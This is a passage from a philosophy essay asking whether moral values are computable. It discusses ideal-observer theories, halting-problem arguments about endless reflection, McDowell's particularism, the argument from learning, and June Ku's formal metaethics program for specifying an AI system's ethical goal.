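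However, a program with a halting oracle could give the verdict using only the rule that Ann should keep her promise, so rightness in these cases is computable relative to the nonmoral facts. One could also object that Ann has no duty to act on a fact she can't learn. If she should press the button only when she has seen the program halt or has a proof that it will, a program can give the verdict by checking her evidence.

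Judges may also disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. If a value is whatever produces a certain response in us, it is unclear what to conclude when we respond differently. A program could simulate ten judges and report that seven approve and three do not, but the definition would not determine which of them were right, so the problem is not about computability. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this point because the theory is absolute as well as dispositional, so two people who disagree about an action can both be making claims about the same observer's reaction. This seems to help only if everyone who fits Firth's description would react the same way, and "otherwise normal" may leave room for differences.

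### Reflection without a deadline

A week may be too short to think through a hard moral question, and any other deadline would also be arbitrary. One could instead define value as what people would settle on if they reflected forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an AI system should aim at, quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment*, is similar in spirit. It refers to "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and applies where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

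Suppose a judge who is not omniscient reflects on Ann's nth promise. She starts by thinking that Ann should leave the button alone, then runs the nth program and changes her mind only if she sees it halt. Her final verdicts always agree with Firth's observer's, but like the final choices of the agent who switched between boxes, they are computable only in the limit.

If the judge always eventually announced that she had finished reflecting, and never changed her mind afterwards, the values would be computable. Computability here depends on whether anything signals the end of reflection, not on how long reflection takes.

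Determining whether reflection will settle at all is even harder. Suppose a program G, given any simulated person and question, makes a series of guesses about whether her reflection will settle, and its guesses always eventually become right and stay right. We can then describe a person who runs G on her own reflection. At each stage, she changes her mind if G's current guess is that she will settle, and keeps her verdict otherwise. If G's guesses end on "will settle", she never stops changing her mind, and if they end on "won't settle", she settles. G is wrong either way, so no such program exists. If value exists only where reflection settles, no program can determine, even in the limit, which of these questions have an answer.

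Few real people are this contrary, and these difficulties also require a judge whose memory can grow without limit. Suppose instead that a simulated judge has a fixed memory of 1,000 bits, behaves deterministically, and receives no new input. She has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so she must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. A program can run the simulation until a state repeats, then check whether her verdict stays the same throughout the cycle. It can therefore compute whether she settles on a verdict and, if she does, which one. A human brain has a far larger memory, but the same argument applies if that memory is finite. Endless reflection yields uncomputable values only if the judge can keep extending her memory with notebooks, or if we idealise her into someone whose mind keeps growing.

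### What a virtuous person perceives

Moral philosophers have long argued about a related question, whether morality can be written down as a set of rules. Particularists think good moral judgment does not depend on rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they regard principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) gives one of the best-known arguments for this. McDowell compares virtue to a perceptual ability. A kind person notices what a situation requires, and this is her reason for acting. She must also notice when something matters more than kindness in the ordinary sense, as when sparing one person's feelings would violate another person's rights. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having the others.

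If a friend is in trouble on the evening of a pleasant party, a virtuous person may see the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and stay to talk. In McDowell's account, her view of the situation silences the party, so that it no longer counts as a reason at all, rather than being weighed against the friend's trouble and outweighed.

McDowell thinks any attempt to write down a ranking of such concerns for every type of situation would fail, however carefully it was done. Cases would inevitably turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong, even to someone who had not changed their mind since writing them. He takes this from Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.

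McDowell calls it a prejudice to think that a person who follows no formula can't be judging consistently. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008. Nothing in the earlier answers ruled this out. We are confident that pupils won't do it, but McDowell thinks it adds nothing to say that they have a mental mechanism containing the rule, since that claim would rest on the same finite evidence. Our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't dismiss moral judgment for depending on it.

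### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with how our moral judgments change as we learn more. We learn that an action breaks a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. If we later learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we judge it wrong again.

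Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument from learning, which goes roughly like this:

1. People learn words such as "wrong" from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply these words correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that wrong actions have something in common, which people have picked up from the examples.

The common feature may be complicated. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to share no single property, only overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues reply that all games could still share the property of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃. They add that predicates apply to things because of what those things are like, so if wrong actions had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" consistently.

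Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield argued that a common feature must be short and clear enough for people to learn, yet hardly anyone has tried to state one for games. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn typical examples instead, since they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that they learn generalisations with exceptions, such as "birds fly". McDowell himself points to a shared way of life. In Tsu's example, an adult in colourful clothes dances for his aged parents. People from the relevant Chinese tradition see an act of filial piety, while an outsider could watch many such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they count as pious.

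Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, also disputes the inference that if we can learn moral concepts, there must be general moral principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that particularists can't allow.

These replies make it doubtful that learning requires a rule anyone could state, but they are much weaker evidence that it requires something no program could do. A program can store typical examples and measure how similar a new case is to each. It can also apply "birds fly" until it is told that Tweety is a penguin.

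### No usable code and no algorithm

An algorithm has to be finite, but it doesn't have to be short or clear enough for people to apply, as a code of conduct does. An artificial neural network, a program that classifies cases by combining many numbers adjusted during training, might classify every case correctly even though nobody could use those numbers as a guide to life. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* presents networks that classify moral cases, in response to Dancy's suggestion that such networks could show how people judge without principles. The paper questions whether they support his view, since cases may be similar along dimensions that short standards try to describe, but a trained network is an algorithm either way.

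The philosopher Paul Churchland notes in *Rules* that wolves and chimpanzees also learn and enforce a complex social order without a code, since they have no language in which to state its rules.

McDowell's claim resembles the halting theorem. He expects any proposed set of rules to fail in some case, just as every program proposed as a solution to the halting problem fails on the program D built from it. If "set of rules" included every possible program, his claim would entail that the virtuous person's verdicts are uncomputable. But the proof of the halting theorem constructs a case where each program fails, whereas McDowell relies on our experience of moral rules.

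McDowell also allows that scientists might use a physiological mechanism to predict how someone will continue a number series. If they could predict a virtuous person's verdicts the same way, and the mechanism were computable, a program could produce every verdict by simulating it. McDowell could reasonably deny that this program is a moral code, because it describes what happens in the person's nervous system and not why an action is right. But his argument is about whether principles can explain her judgments, so it does not rule out an algorithm that predicts them. The comparison with arithmetic supports this reading, because on his account adding 2 depends just as much on our shared sense of similarity, and adding 2 is computable.

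In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) attributes to particularists the stronger claim that one cannot state "in finite terms" when a nonmoral feature of a situation provides a reason, or how several reasons combine. Taken literally, this would rule out an algorithm for moral verdicts, because a program's text is a finite statement. It would also mean that any judge whom a program can simulate gets some moral questions wrong. A particularist who accepts that a program can simulate any human being would then have to say that even the most virtuous person sometimes errs, or else retreat to the weaker claim that nobody can state the principles in a form that explains the verdicts.

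The argument from learning does not establish that morality is computable either. Someone could learn the practice of the agent who takes an apple or a pear according to the digits of a constant equal to K from a few examples and a short explanation, and then extend it correctly to every new tray. People would learn the pattern from finitely many cases, but no algorithm would produce it. To conclude that a learned pattern is computable, one also has to assume that the learner and everything the learner consults are computable.

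The principle that predicates apply because of what things are like does not imply that moral values are computable. It implies that two actions with the same nonmoral features have the same moral status, so moral status is a function of those features. But some functions are uncomputable. For example, whether a program halts depends entirely on its text and input, yet no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

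### Ku's program for rational values

June Ku, who works on AI and moral philosophy, has tried to write the algorithm. Ku sees conceptual analysis as a way to turn an unclear question into a well-defined "empirical / mathematical one". *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) presents a program meant to define an ethical goal for an AI system. The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and assumes unlimited computing power.

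The program works in stages:

1. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm's structure has to match the brain's causal processes, describe its behaviour as briefly as possible, and be charitable, which means presenting the person as coherent and rational.
2. It assigns meanings to the parts of this description, starting with sensations that refer to their own occurrence and building up other concepts from them by logic and causal relations.
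3. It considers how the person might develop and combines the values of these possible later selves. Those that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions get more weight, as long as their values have not become distorted for unrelated reasons.
4. It translates each person's rational values into claims about the world, so that it can compare them, and looks for a compromise. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes the compromise as a centre of gravity between people's utility functions.

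A commenter on the 2019 post expected to find functions in the code that nobody knows how to compute. Ku asked for an example and said the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. She thought a finite approximation could replace it and that the rest should be computable, though it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time.

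The exception matters more than this suggests. A program can look for shorter and shorter descriptions of a brain's behaviour, but it can't always tell whether it has found the shortest, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the right output. As Ku originally defines them, the rational values may therefore be computable only in the limit. A cut-off would make them computable, but the choice of cut-off could affect the answer. Suppose two descriptions match someone's brain equally well, but she wants to give up coffee only in the first. After a million steps the first might have the shorter known program, and after a billion steps the second might. Unless there is a reason to prefer one cut-off, her values would depend on when the program stopped searching.

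Ku's method also depends heavily on other assumptions. It considers how a brain would respond to every possible input, and a program can finish doing this only if the number of inputs is finite. The causal model also has to be computable, which rules out laws that contain a constant equal to K. In the discussion of her later summary, Ku acknowledged that the first version assumes a list of the kinds of things the world contains, perhaps supplied by an oracle.

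The requirement of charity is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable. It helps rule out the account in which a tea drinker hates tea and always chooses the worst drink. But Ku regards the result as more than an observer's interpretation. In a comment on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she argues that a physical state really is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role, and her program is meant to specify those roles.

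Readers also questioned the later stages. One asked how to measure whether a change in someone's values is an unrelated distortion. Another noted that the compromise only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed that she would probably have to define people's preferences over gambles instead. The same reader observed that treating two outcomes as one can change the compromise.

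Ku's program would not refute McDowell even if it worked perfectly, because it contains no list of right and wrong actions and reaches its verdicts by examining people who may judge each case as McDowell describes. The fact that it always stops would not show that its verdicts are morally correct either, unless one accepts Ku's account of what moral value is.
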